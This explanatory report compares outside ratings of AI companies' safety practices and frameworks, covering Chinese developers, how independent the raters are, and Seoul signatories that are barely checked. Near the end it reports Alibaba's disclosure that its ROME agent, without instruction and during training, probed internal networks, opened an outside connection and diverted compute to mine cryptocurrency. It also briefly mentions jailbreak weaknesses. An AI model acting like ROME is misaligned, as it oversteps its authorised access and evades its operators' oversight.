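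By July 2025 Google DeepMind had 21% on this scorecard, with almost 16 of those points coming from safety research and risk assessment. Meta earned nearly four of its five points from safety research and almost nothing for risk assessment. SaferAI scores only frameworks, so it gives no credit for published research or past tests.

Meta did well with SaferAI because of what it put in writing. Its framework describes specific scenarios, such as an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, and how an AI model could contribute to each. This earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Still, Meta leads Google DeepMind by only one percentage point. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising Google DeepMind from 25% to 50% on three of them would put it level with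 Meta or slightly ahead.

The AI Safety Index allows a rough test of this explanation because it has an overall score and a separate grade for frameworks. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points overall, but their framework grades are only one step apart, a C and a C-. The test is imperfect because both companies had updated their frameworks by then.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall (July 2026) | AI Safety Index, frameworks only (July 2026) | SaferAI (2025) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) |
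|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% | 3% |

Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column. Only neighbours swap places between columns, with Meta above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and Google DeepMind above OpenAI on AI Lab Watch. The Transparency Index has a similar order, with Anthropic and Google above OpenAI, OpenAI above Meta, and xAI at the bottom. The gaps between scores vary much more. Meta's score is about half of Anthropic's in the AI Safety Index, three-fifths in SaferAI's ratings and less than a fifth on AI Lab Watch.

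Stein-Perlman called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he stood by the words more than the numbers. A commenter on his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why the scorecard had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He replied that they were much better than nothing or any substitute then available. That seems a fair defence, given the clear gaps between the top three companies and the rest, but it would not justify reading much into xAI's two-point lead over DeepSeek.

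### Are the raters independent of each other?

Raters share a good deal of their work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked separately. The Future of Life Institute uses evidence from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative supported its work on whistleblowing policies. The institute acknowledges this in its report and leaves the scoring to its own panel. The panel can therefore disagree with SaferAI's judgements, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the panel might never see it.

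Some of the raters have also published together. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined the institute's panel for the July 2026 edition. He co-wrote Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues' *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who both worked on SaferAI's ratings. The paper has 29 authors, and such collaboration is normal in a small field. It suggests that the raters may share assumptions about what good risk management looks like, but it is no reason to suspect Trager's grades.

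The connection between SaferAI and G42 is more awkward, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 ranked that high because of its 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic's score. This could have happened without favouritism, since people who know a checklist can help a company write a document that satisfies it. The resulting framework may be better, but G42's score then partly measures the help it received. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the connection and had every score reviewed, but all six authors worked at SaferAI. The best safeguard is the published reasoning, which would let an outsider rescore G42's framework.

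The Transparency Index had a potential conflict of interest involving Google, one of the companies it scores. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job there in October 2025, two months before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* discloses this on its first page. The team did about as much as a small team could to limit the conflict. It had finalised every score before he started, he took no further part, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

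### An advocate as a grader

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the same risks that it grades companies on. In a December 2025 Los Angeles Times article, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that AI was the only American industry making powerful technology that was "completely unregulated". One indicator in the Index covers how companies engage with AI safety regulation. Another records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that statement and still manage its own risks well.

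These indicators can have only a small effect on a grade. If a reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, each would be worth at most 0.07 points of a company's overall score. The institute probably affects grades more by choosing the panel, the indicators and the evidence. Its main safeguard is that outside experts, selected partly for having no conflicts of interest, assign all the grades. It also publishes the grading sheets and companies' survey answers, and gives an address for corrections.

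Some of the experts are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that advocates for the ethical regulation of AI. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2026 grades, he called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel like this may well be stricter than one drawn from, say, industrial safety engineers. Strong opinions are not a conflict of interest, though, and it would be hard to find seven experts on AI safety without them.

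A strict panel would lower everyone's grades but might not change their order. The institute's concerns are most likely to affect the results in the Existential Safety domain, which covers how companies would control systems at least as capable as humans. Six of the nine companies got an F there. If we leave that domain out and average the published letter grades for the other five domains, the only change in the order is that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by 0.01. A reader who thinks the institute exaggerates existential risk therefore has reason to think the grades are too low, but little reason to doubt their order.

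## How did Zhipu AI and DeepSeek score?

Neither Zhipu AI nor DeepSeek has scored above a D overall in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Zhipu AI got a D in the first edition, in December 2024, which did not cover DeepSeek. The table shows both companies' grades since then, with Alibaba Cloud's latest grades for comparison.

| Company and edition | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
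|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, July 2025 | F (0.62) | F | D | F | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai, December 2025 | D (1.12) | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- |
| Z.ai, July 2026 | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek, July 2025 | F (0.37) | F | D | F | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek, December 2025 | D (1.02) | D | D+ | F | F | D | C- |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
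| *Alibaba Cloud, July 2026* | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |

Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and DeepSeek both received an F in July 2025 and rose to a D five months later. In 2026 both scores fell again, Z.ai's to just above an F and DeepSeek's to an F. Z.ai has scored higher than DeepSeek in every edition that covered both, by 0.25 points, then 0.10, then 0.41. Alibaba Cloud entered the Index in December 2025 with a D- (0.98), and its score has changed less.

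### Why both grades rose in December 2025

Between July and December 2025, Zhipu AI gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek gained 0.65. The five Western companies gained about 0.11 on average, and none gained more than 0.32, so more generous scoring for everyone does not fully explain the two larger gains.

Z.ai's rise partly reflects what it did, or at least disclosed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai was the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. It also had them test its models before using them widely in-house. Its leadership endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and it said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Z.ai's score for Risk Assessment rose from an F to 1.50, ahead of xAI and Meta.

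DeepSeek's rise is harder to explain by new conduct. The institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI and that the company had helped write national safety standards. But the institute was still evaluating R1, which DeepSeek had released in January 2025, and was still asking the company to publish basic evaluations. DeepSeek's Risk Assessment grade nevertheless rose from an F to a D.

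The Future of Life Institute had also replaced two tests of how well models resist attack, one from Britain's AI safety institute and one from Cisco, because it could not repeat them on newer models. This probably helped DeepSeek, which the institute had told in July to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", meaning that users could easily bypass its model's safeguards. The new tests also covered jailbreaks, but alongside other problems such as deception and overconfidence.

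Finally, the December reviewers were the first to receive a briefing on Chinese regulation. Two people also joined the panel, including Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The reviewers commended practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. DeepSeek gained most in Information Sharing, where the Future of Life Institute mentions incident reporting and work on national standards. Much of DeepSeek's improvement probably came from what the panel had learned about China, though outsiders can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the new reviewers.

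### Why they fell again in 2026

Z.ai's score fell by 0.24 points between December 2025 and July 2026. Its drop in Risk Assessment, from 1.50 to an F, accounted for at least 0.13 of that. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external testing before deployment. It may have stopped using outside evaluators, or it may have read the question differently. The institute had rewritten this part of the survey to ask about evaluators' financial and other ties to the company.

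Z.ai did publish one seemingly relevant result, a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, although Anthropic's entry lists the same benchmark among its safety evaluations. The distinction is defensible because Anthropic used its results to judge how much risk its model posed, while Z.ai reported a capability without saying what level would be dangerous.

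DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, more than any other company in that edition. The institute gave it an F for Risk Assessment because it found no evaluations of the V4 model for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation. The institute had also complained of missing evaluations in December, when DeepSeek got a D, so the new grade looks more like a correction than a sign of worse conduct.

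The grades for Governance and Accountability are also hard to explain by the companies' conduct. Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D+ in July 2025, a D in December and an F in 2026, but neither had a public whistleblowing policy at any of those dates. The domain also covers company structure, so other evidence may have changed. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, so some of the fall may come from different people judging the same lack of a policy.

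Z.ai's score in Current Harms improved, while DeepSeek's got worse. Reviewers had four sets of benchmark results for this domain, shown below with the results for Google DeepMind and Mistral. Stanford's HELM Safety covers problems such as jailbreaks and social discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests that violate regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's average combines six tests, including one for lying under pressure.

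| Company | Current Harms grade (July 2026) | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Z.ai's better grade seems to reflect a real change in its models. In December, the Future of Life Institute told it to improve on operational and content risks. Its GLM 5.1 model then got the best AIR-Bench score of the eight companies with results, and the best marks in both of those areas. Excessive caution may explain some of these results, though. On XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model avoids harm while remaining helpful, GLM 5.1 scored only 0.46, while every other company's model scored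 at least 0.75.

DeepSeek's D- is more puzzling, because its benchmark results are close to those of Google DeepMind, which got a C. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on benchmarks than the other companies, but this is clearly true only of Mistral.

A new indicator on safety incidents may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's entry describes a database that researchers at the security company Wiz found open to anyone on the internet in January 2025, before DeepSeek first appeared in the Index. It held more than a million records, including users' chats. The database became inaccessible within about half an hour of Wiz's warning, but DeepSeek never replied. Because of the new indicator, this earlier failure counted toward DeepSeek's 2026 grade.

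The other new indicator covers military use, and the institute warns reviewers that the evidence for it varies in strength. American companies announced many of their defence contracts themselves, while much of the material on the Chinese companies consists of allegations by the American government. Z.ai and Alibaba deny the allegations, and DeepSeek has not answered them. In their comments, the reviewers explicitly counted military work against Anthropic alone, so this indicator may have had little effect on the Chinese companies' grades.

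### A broken promise and a promise never made

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but still has not published a safety framework. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told it to publish the framework "promised at the AI Summit in Seoul". By 2026 the institute used the same words to advise Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a full framework, and did not mention Seoul.

In its 2026 grading sheet for Safety Frameworks, the Future of Life Institute also treats the three Chinese companies alike. It puts them in one column and cites the domestic Chinese safety commitments, which all three signed in 2024. For Mistral, it cites the Seoul commitments. The Chinese commitments, published by a research institute under China's industry ministry, call on companies to test their systems regularly for security weaknesses and to strengthen their assessment of how people could misuse AI in "frontier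 fields".

Z.ai is the only one of the three companies that could lose marks for breaking a Seoul promise, but it seems to have lost few marks, if any, for this. It got a D- for Safety Frameworks while DeepSeek got an F, partly because reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai has a worse record than DeepSeek if they are judged only by what each promised to publish.

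Z.ai has been much more willing than DeepSeek to answer questions. It completed the Future of Life Institute's survey in both December 2025 and July 2026, and DeepSeek completed neither. Z.ai also told the institute that it would disclose system prompts (a model's standing instructions) to regulators if safety tests put a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. This implies that Z.ai has at least one risk threshold. Safety frameworks are supposed to contain such thresholds, so Z.ai has apparently done some of the work that it promised at Seoul to publish.

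The Future of Life Institute may have mistakenly credited Alibaba Cloud for some of Z.ai's safety practices. In the 2026 grading sheet for Current Harms, Alibaba Cloud's entry includes survey answers about emergency drills, a 24-hour duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey. The answers probably came from Z.ai, whose incident-response arrangements the institute praises elsewhere. Both companies got a C- in the domain, and their overall scores differ by only 0.01.

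Two other raters scored DeepSeek in 2025, but neither scored Zhipu AI. AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek 1%, two points below xAI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave it 32 out of 100, one point above Meta, and gave Alibaba 26. DeepSeek's two very different scores are compatible because it publishes a good deal about its models but very little about their dangers.

### Is the Index unfair to Chinese developers?

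Critics can reasonably object that the AI Safety Index rewards things American AI companies often do, such as publishing voluntary policies, signing international pledges and answering questionnaires from nonprofits. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company took part in a particular voluntary scheme: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code of Practice, a reporting process run by the G7 (China is not a member), the institute's own survey and the superintelligence statement, which the institute also issued. The domestic Chinese commitments are not an indicator. Three of the four Governance and Accountability indicators are about whistleblowing.

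The Future of Life Institute raised this objection when it gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025. It wrote that self-governance and information-sharing were "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture", and that China relied less on self-governance because it already regulated advanced AI. Its later briefings add that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them.

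The briefings help reviewers interpret missing evidence, but they do not change the indicators. A company that reports privately to a regulator is still marked "Not Mentioned" in the grading sheet. Reviewers can compensate by weighting the indicators differently, and they seem to have done so in December 2025. They had a similar briefing in 2026, but DeepSeek lost most of what it had gained.

However, according to the briefing on Risk Assessment, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. A company can therefore obey every Chinese law without testing whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Regulation that does not cover these risks cannot replace the company's own work on them.

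In 2026 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the rating of each of the three Chinese companies "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The scores only partly support this. All three companies face the same national rules, yet Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. If reviewers gave each company equal credit for those rules, that credit could be at most 0.47, which is a little over half of Z.ai's score. The rest of Z.ai's score must then come from differences between the companies, such as Z.ai's survey answers and its models' better benchmark results.

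The institute's recommendations to the three companies are also identical, even though its reviewers gave the companies different grades, and they don't fit all three equally well. In one, the institute says that the company has no clear whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents". But the same edition mentions documented retaliation by Alibaba against an employee who reported a sexual assault. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also noted that Alibaba's code of ethics refers to established channels for raising concerns.

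Z.ai may also have reason to find the institute's comments on deferring to the authorities confusing, though they are consistent. In December the institute described Z.ai's willingness to defer to them in an emergency as progress towards external oversight. In July 2026 it warned all three companies that deferring entirely to government guidance was "complete passivity". A company can accept orders in an emergency and still do its own research on controlling advanced AI. But it gets little credit for deference if the government has not yet told it what to do about the most serious risks.

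Chinese companies sometimes get credit for safeguards without direct evidence that they use them. The Future of Life Institute marks all three as watermarking their text and images because a national standard requires it, but cites no evidence about each company's own system. It judged most of the Western companies on what it could find about their systems, and found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

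One way to test the objection is to leave out "Information Sharing" and "Governance and Accountability", the two domains that depend most on voluntary disclosure and corporate custom. Rounding makes averages calculated from letter grades lower than the official scores, so both averages compared here use letter grades. Without the two domains, Z.ai's average rises from 0.57 to 0.60, while Alibaba Cloud's falls from 0.68 to 0.60 and DeepSeek's from 0.23 to 0.18. The nine companies stay in their published order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie. The two domains that look most biased against Chinese companies therefore did little to lower their averages.

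The Current Harms scores support the critics better. This domain depends less on published policies than the others, and in it Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta and xAI. Their low overall grades come mostly from what they have not published. It is still fair to criticize Z.ai for not publishing a framework, because it agreed to do so at Seoul.

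### What Chinese sources add

The institute uses Chinese-language evidence, and not all of it helps the companies. Its entry on Z.ai cites a notice in which China's National Cyber Security Information Centre found that the company's Qingyan chatbot collected more information than users had authorised. The privacy section also cites Z.ai's policy, under which the company by default uses people's inputs to improve its models.

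Some of the most useful Chinese evidence may not be public, so translation cannot solve the whole problem. Companies must file information about their algorithms and carry out security assessments before launching certain services. An outsider who reads Chinese could learn what the rules require but would still need the completed assessments to know how well Z.ai or DeepSeek did. More Chinese reviewers could help judge the public evidence. Only one of the seven people on the 2026 panel, Yi Zeng, works in China.

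Alibaba has shown that a Chinese developer can volunteer embarrassing information. Its staff reported in a research paper that an AI agent called ROME began probing internal networks during training without being instructed to. The agent also opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected this before the research team did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed" the incident.

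## Which signatories are barely checked, and what is unknown about them?

Outside raters currently look at the wider conduct of seven of the 20 signatories. They score another seven only on the text of their safety frameworks, and IBM only on how much it discloses about its models. None of the six raters has a current score for the other five: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. For these companies, METR's list records only whether they have published a framework.

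The table places each signatory at the deepest level of checking it gets. It leaves out AI Lab Watch, which is no longer updated, and the Midas Project's grades from February 2025.

| Deepest current check | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wider conduct, including the company's answers to a survey | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 5 |
| Wider conduct, from public evidence alone | Mistral AI, xAI | 2 |
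| Text of the safety framework | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | 7 |
| Disclosures about models, with no framework on severe risks | IBM | 1 |
| Whether a framework exists | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute | 5 |

A company can be checked closely and still get a poor grade. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, but readers can look up the evidence on it for 37 indicators, and none of the raters has compiled anything similar for MiniMax. The bottom row may also be slightly out of date, because METR's list dates from December 2025 and one of the five may have published a framework since.

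Companies outside the Index do not get the Future of Life Institute's survey either. The survey has 16 questions about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices and teams, six about outside testing before deployment and three about models that companies use internally. Public documents often don't cover these subjects. Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, which is a small piece of evidence about their openness. The institute did not ask Microsoft or Amazon, so there is no such evidence about them.

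### Seven companies scored only on their frameworks

SaferAI's scores average 15% for Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia, and 25% for the five companies that the AI Safety Index also covers. METR's comparison of the frameworks shows more specifically what each company has promised. The table shows five of the elements METR looked for. "Full-strength testing" means that the company intends to test its models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do.

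| Company | SaferAI score | Capability thresholds | Full-strength testing | Timing of tests | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
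| Naver | 10% | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these promises would be hard to apply. Naver has conditions for halting deployment and Nvidia has conditions for halting development, but METR found capability thresholds in neither framework, so an outsider would struggle to say when either company should stop. Instead of using thresholds, Nvidia sorts risks by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, which probably leaves more to the company's judgement.

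Magic's framework names four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that replicate and adapt on their own, and potentially help with biological weapons. Magic committed to developing detailed tests for all four, with advice from experts, before it deploys frontier coding models. SaferAI's researchers gave the whole framework 11%. They can judge how precise the commitment is, but their score doesn't show whether Magic has built any of the tests.

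To check whether Magic has kept its promise, an outsider would need to know whether it has deployed a model that counts as frontier, when it finished the tests, and what the results were. No current rating covers these questions for Magic. Magic could also keep the promise with weak tests, since METR found no commitment in Magic's framework to draw out a model's full capabilities.

An auditor with access to the company could answer such questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commission such reviews. If G42 does so and publishes the results, outsiders could know more about its compliance than about that of most companies in the AI Safety Index. A review that only G42 reads might still improve its practices,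 but it would not help outsiders judge them.

In September 2026, Nvidia also joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent auditing and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The other five companies are already in the AI Safety Index. None of the signatories without a current score took part, so the agreement mostly adds scrutiny of companies that already received the most.

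### Older evidence from the White House commitments

Some of the less-checked companies have older scores for their conduct, based on a different set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, security for model weights and research on social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met each one.

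Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded commitments, such as "advance privacy", which doesn't specify how much would be enough.

Ten of the 16 companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and the AI Safety Index does not cover six of those ten. All 16 companies averaged 53%.

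| Signatory outside the AI Safety Index | White House study (evidence to end of 2024) | SaferAI score (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection AI | 37% | – |

The two columns measure different things on different scales, so the lower numbers on the right do not show a decline. Both columns rank the companies in the same order, except that Microsoft and Amazon tie in SaferAI's ratings. This modestly supports the view that Microsoft and Amazon take safety more seriously than Cohere, though large companies also tend to publish more. There is no comparable evidence about G42, Magic or Naver, which did not make the White House commitments.

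A zero on an indicator means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, but the company may still have acted. For most of the commitments, the company never promised to publish evidence, so how much a zero reveals depends on what was promised.

One commitment was to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them. Eight companies scored zero on it. Companies have a strong reason to advertise such a scheme, since outsiders can't use it unless they know about it. If a careful search finds no scheme, there probably isn't one.

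Eleven companies scored zero on security for model weights, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI and Nvidia. A zero is weaker evidence here, because describing defences in detail could help a thief, but it is still some evidence, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three security indicators with public documents. IBM's zero may matter less than the others because its main model is open, and a company does not need to guard weights it has already released.

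Five signatories have no current score, and the study covers only one of them, Inflection AI. Its 37% comes from meeting 11 of the 30 indicators. At least 14 of the 16 companies met seven of those 11, so Inflection AI earned only four points that nearly every company didn't also get. Four of the seven widely met indicators are about labelling AI-generated sound and images, and companies that generate neither got those points automatically.

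One of those four is to its credit, though. Only Inflection AI and Google met the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. Both had made safety assessments part of launching a model and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two companies in the study, did not meet it.

Inflection AI was also one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, in July 2023. It scored 30 percentage points below the next lowest of the seven. When MIT Technology Review asked all seven about their progress a year later, Inflection AI was the only one that did not respond.

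This evidence is now almost two years old, and it stops six weeks before the deadline for publishing a Seoul framework. An even older comparison, by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, scored companies' stated safety policies against best practices recommended by the British government. It gave Amazon 58% and Anthropic 82%. Its reviewers praised the physical security of Amazon's data centres but marked the company down for not committing to outside audits. Nobody has updated either comparison, so neither shows whether Amazon has improved.

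### Five signatories without a current score

The five signatories in the bottom row of the first table have little in common except the lack of a score.

| Signatory | Published framework | Still building frontier models? | Older scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | None | No | None |
| MiniMax | None | Probably | None |
| Inflection AI | None | Unclear | Transparency Index (2023), White House study (2024 evidence), Seoul Commitment Tracker (February 2025) |
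| Samsung Electronics | For AI on its devices only | Unclear | Seoul Commitment Tracker (February 2025) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Unclear | Seoul Commitment Tracker (February 2025) |

Of the barely checked signatories, 01.AI has the best excuse. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that it has moved from building frontier models to providing AI infrastructure for businesses. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, attributed the change to DeepSeek's effect on the cost of training models, and said that only a few companies with practically unlimited resources could still afford to build them from scratch. 01.AI now takes other developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download, and trains them further for its customers. Half of its business is outside China, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started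 selling enterprise data infrastructure*.

However, 01.AI promised a framework for frontier models when it joined the Seoul commitments, only weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Lee gives that release as his reason for no longer building such models. 01.AI has not given up training altogether, since it still offers in its *Company Overview* to train models for particular industries and for governments.

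Fine-tuning can also disable a model's safeguards. One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether developers protect their models against this, but none of the six raters looks systematically at companies like 01.AI, which do the fine-tuning.

Most of the Seoul commitments stop applying to a company that falls behind the industry's frontier. For companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023, those commitments instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A similar rule would cover 01.AI whenever it trained a model better than its previous best, even if it was far behind its competitors.

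MiniMax, which no rater has ever scored, is a more worrying gap. Semafor contrasts 01.AI with China's other "AI Tigers" (the country's leading AI start-ups), which are still building frontier models. Journalists usually count MiniMax as one of them. If so, it lacks 01.AI's excuse. Its character chatbots also raise questions about harm to current users, which the AI Safety Index would examine if it covered MiniMax.

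It is harder to tell what Inflection AI does now. On its website, the company describes its aim as AI that is "more relational than transactional" and that understands its users and their lives. It also says it had one of the first foundation models three years earlier. This description would fit either a company that still trains its own models or one that builds on other companies' models. The two would have quite different duties under the Seoul text.

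Inflection AI has the longest record of scores among the five. It scored 37% in the White House study and well below the average of 37 out of 100 in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023. Both results are too old to show how it handles safety today.

Samsung has at least published its on-device framework. The models it covers are unlikely to be among the industry's most capable, because phones and similar devices have much less memory and computing power than a data centre. But the framework would not cover a larger model that Samsung trained to run on servers, and Samsung has published no equivalent document for such a model.

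Anyone with suitable hardware can download one of the Technology Innovation Institute's open models and test whether it gives dangerous help, without asking permission. But they cannot find out whether the institute ran such tests before releasing the model. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a chatbot, because no developer can recall weights that other people have copied.

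In February 2025, the Midas Project gave six of the original 16 signatories an F and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six of the 16, including Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, still have no framework for severe risks from frontier models, so most of them are probably among the companies that got an F.

### IBM's high score for transparency

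*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company disclosed. On severe risks, however, it has published only a summary of its existing AI governance practices. Although readers can learn a great deal about how IBM built its main model, they can learn very little about which dangers would lead it to withhold a model.

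The Transparency Index mostly covers subjects other than severe risks, so there is no contradiction here. IBM may well think that it has no frontier models and so has no thresholds to set, but it could say so in a framework. METR has written an example for companies in this position, called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". A short document explaining why a company's models are below the frontier, and what it would do if that changed, would do much to keep the promise. The same applies to 01.AI, and perhaps to Inflection AI and Samsung.

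### How rating only publishers flatters the field

SaferAI scores only companies with a framework, which makes the signatories as a group look better than they are. The median of its 12 scores is 18%. The median falls to 13.5% if we count the six non-publishers that Stelling and colleagues name as zero, and to 10.5% for all 20 signatories if we also count IBM and Samsung as zero. The mean falls from 19% for the 12 companies to about 11% for the 20.

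The zeros in this illustration are a convention. A company with no framework scores zero because it mentions none of SaferAI's practices. That score would be a poor estimate of the company's conduct, because a company can take precautions without writing them up. IBM's summary and Samsung's on-device framework would probably earn a few marks.

The medians do not depend on the scores being exactly zero, though. The median for 18 companies would still be 13.5% if the six non-publishers had each scored as much as 11%, and the median for all 20 would still be 10.5% if all eight companies had scored as much as 10%. Cohere got only 8% for a framework it wrote, so companies without one seem unlikely to do much better.

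The AI Safety Index's reviewers grade every company it covers on frameworks, whether or not the company has published one. But eight signatories have no framework on severe frontier risks, and the index leaves out six of them.

### What outsiders can see without a rating

Outsiders can tell whether a company has kept its promise to publish a framework even when raters leave that company out. METR's list shows that neither MiniMax nor Mistral had published one by December 2025, although only Mistral has a grade. Other promises vary a good deal in how much an outsider can check.

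| Seoul promise | What an outsider would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The company's website |
| Set thresholds and explain them | The framework, if there is one |
| Explain how outsiders take part | The framework or another public statement |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The public terms of the scheme |
| Help users recognise AI-generated images and sound | The product itself |
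| Assess severe risks before deployment | A detailed report on the model, which the company may not publish |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Mostly internal records |
| Monitor how close models are to the thresholds | Internal test results |
| Halt if it cannot reduce the risks enough | Internal records, or someone willing to disclose them |

A rater mainly saves readers work on the first five promises. A journalist could check in an afternoon, for example, whether Naver pays people who find flaws in its models. The last four require someone to collect scattered evidence, question the company and compare its answers with what it promised. The lack of a rater matters most for these four, because most of them leave little public evidence.

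Raters cannot fully make up for missing evidence, even at the companies they cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks as limited so far, because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits. An Index grade is therefore far from proof that a company has kept or broken its promises about testing. But outsiders have some evidence about OpenAI's tests and almost none about MiniMax's.

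xAI shows what that evidence can reveal about thresholds. The company put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, then left them out of the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft and because results for Grok 4 were available to compare with it. Nobody could catch MiniMax or Inflection AI in the same way, since neither has published a threshold for its models to exceed.

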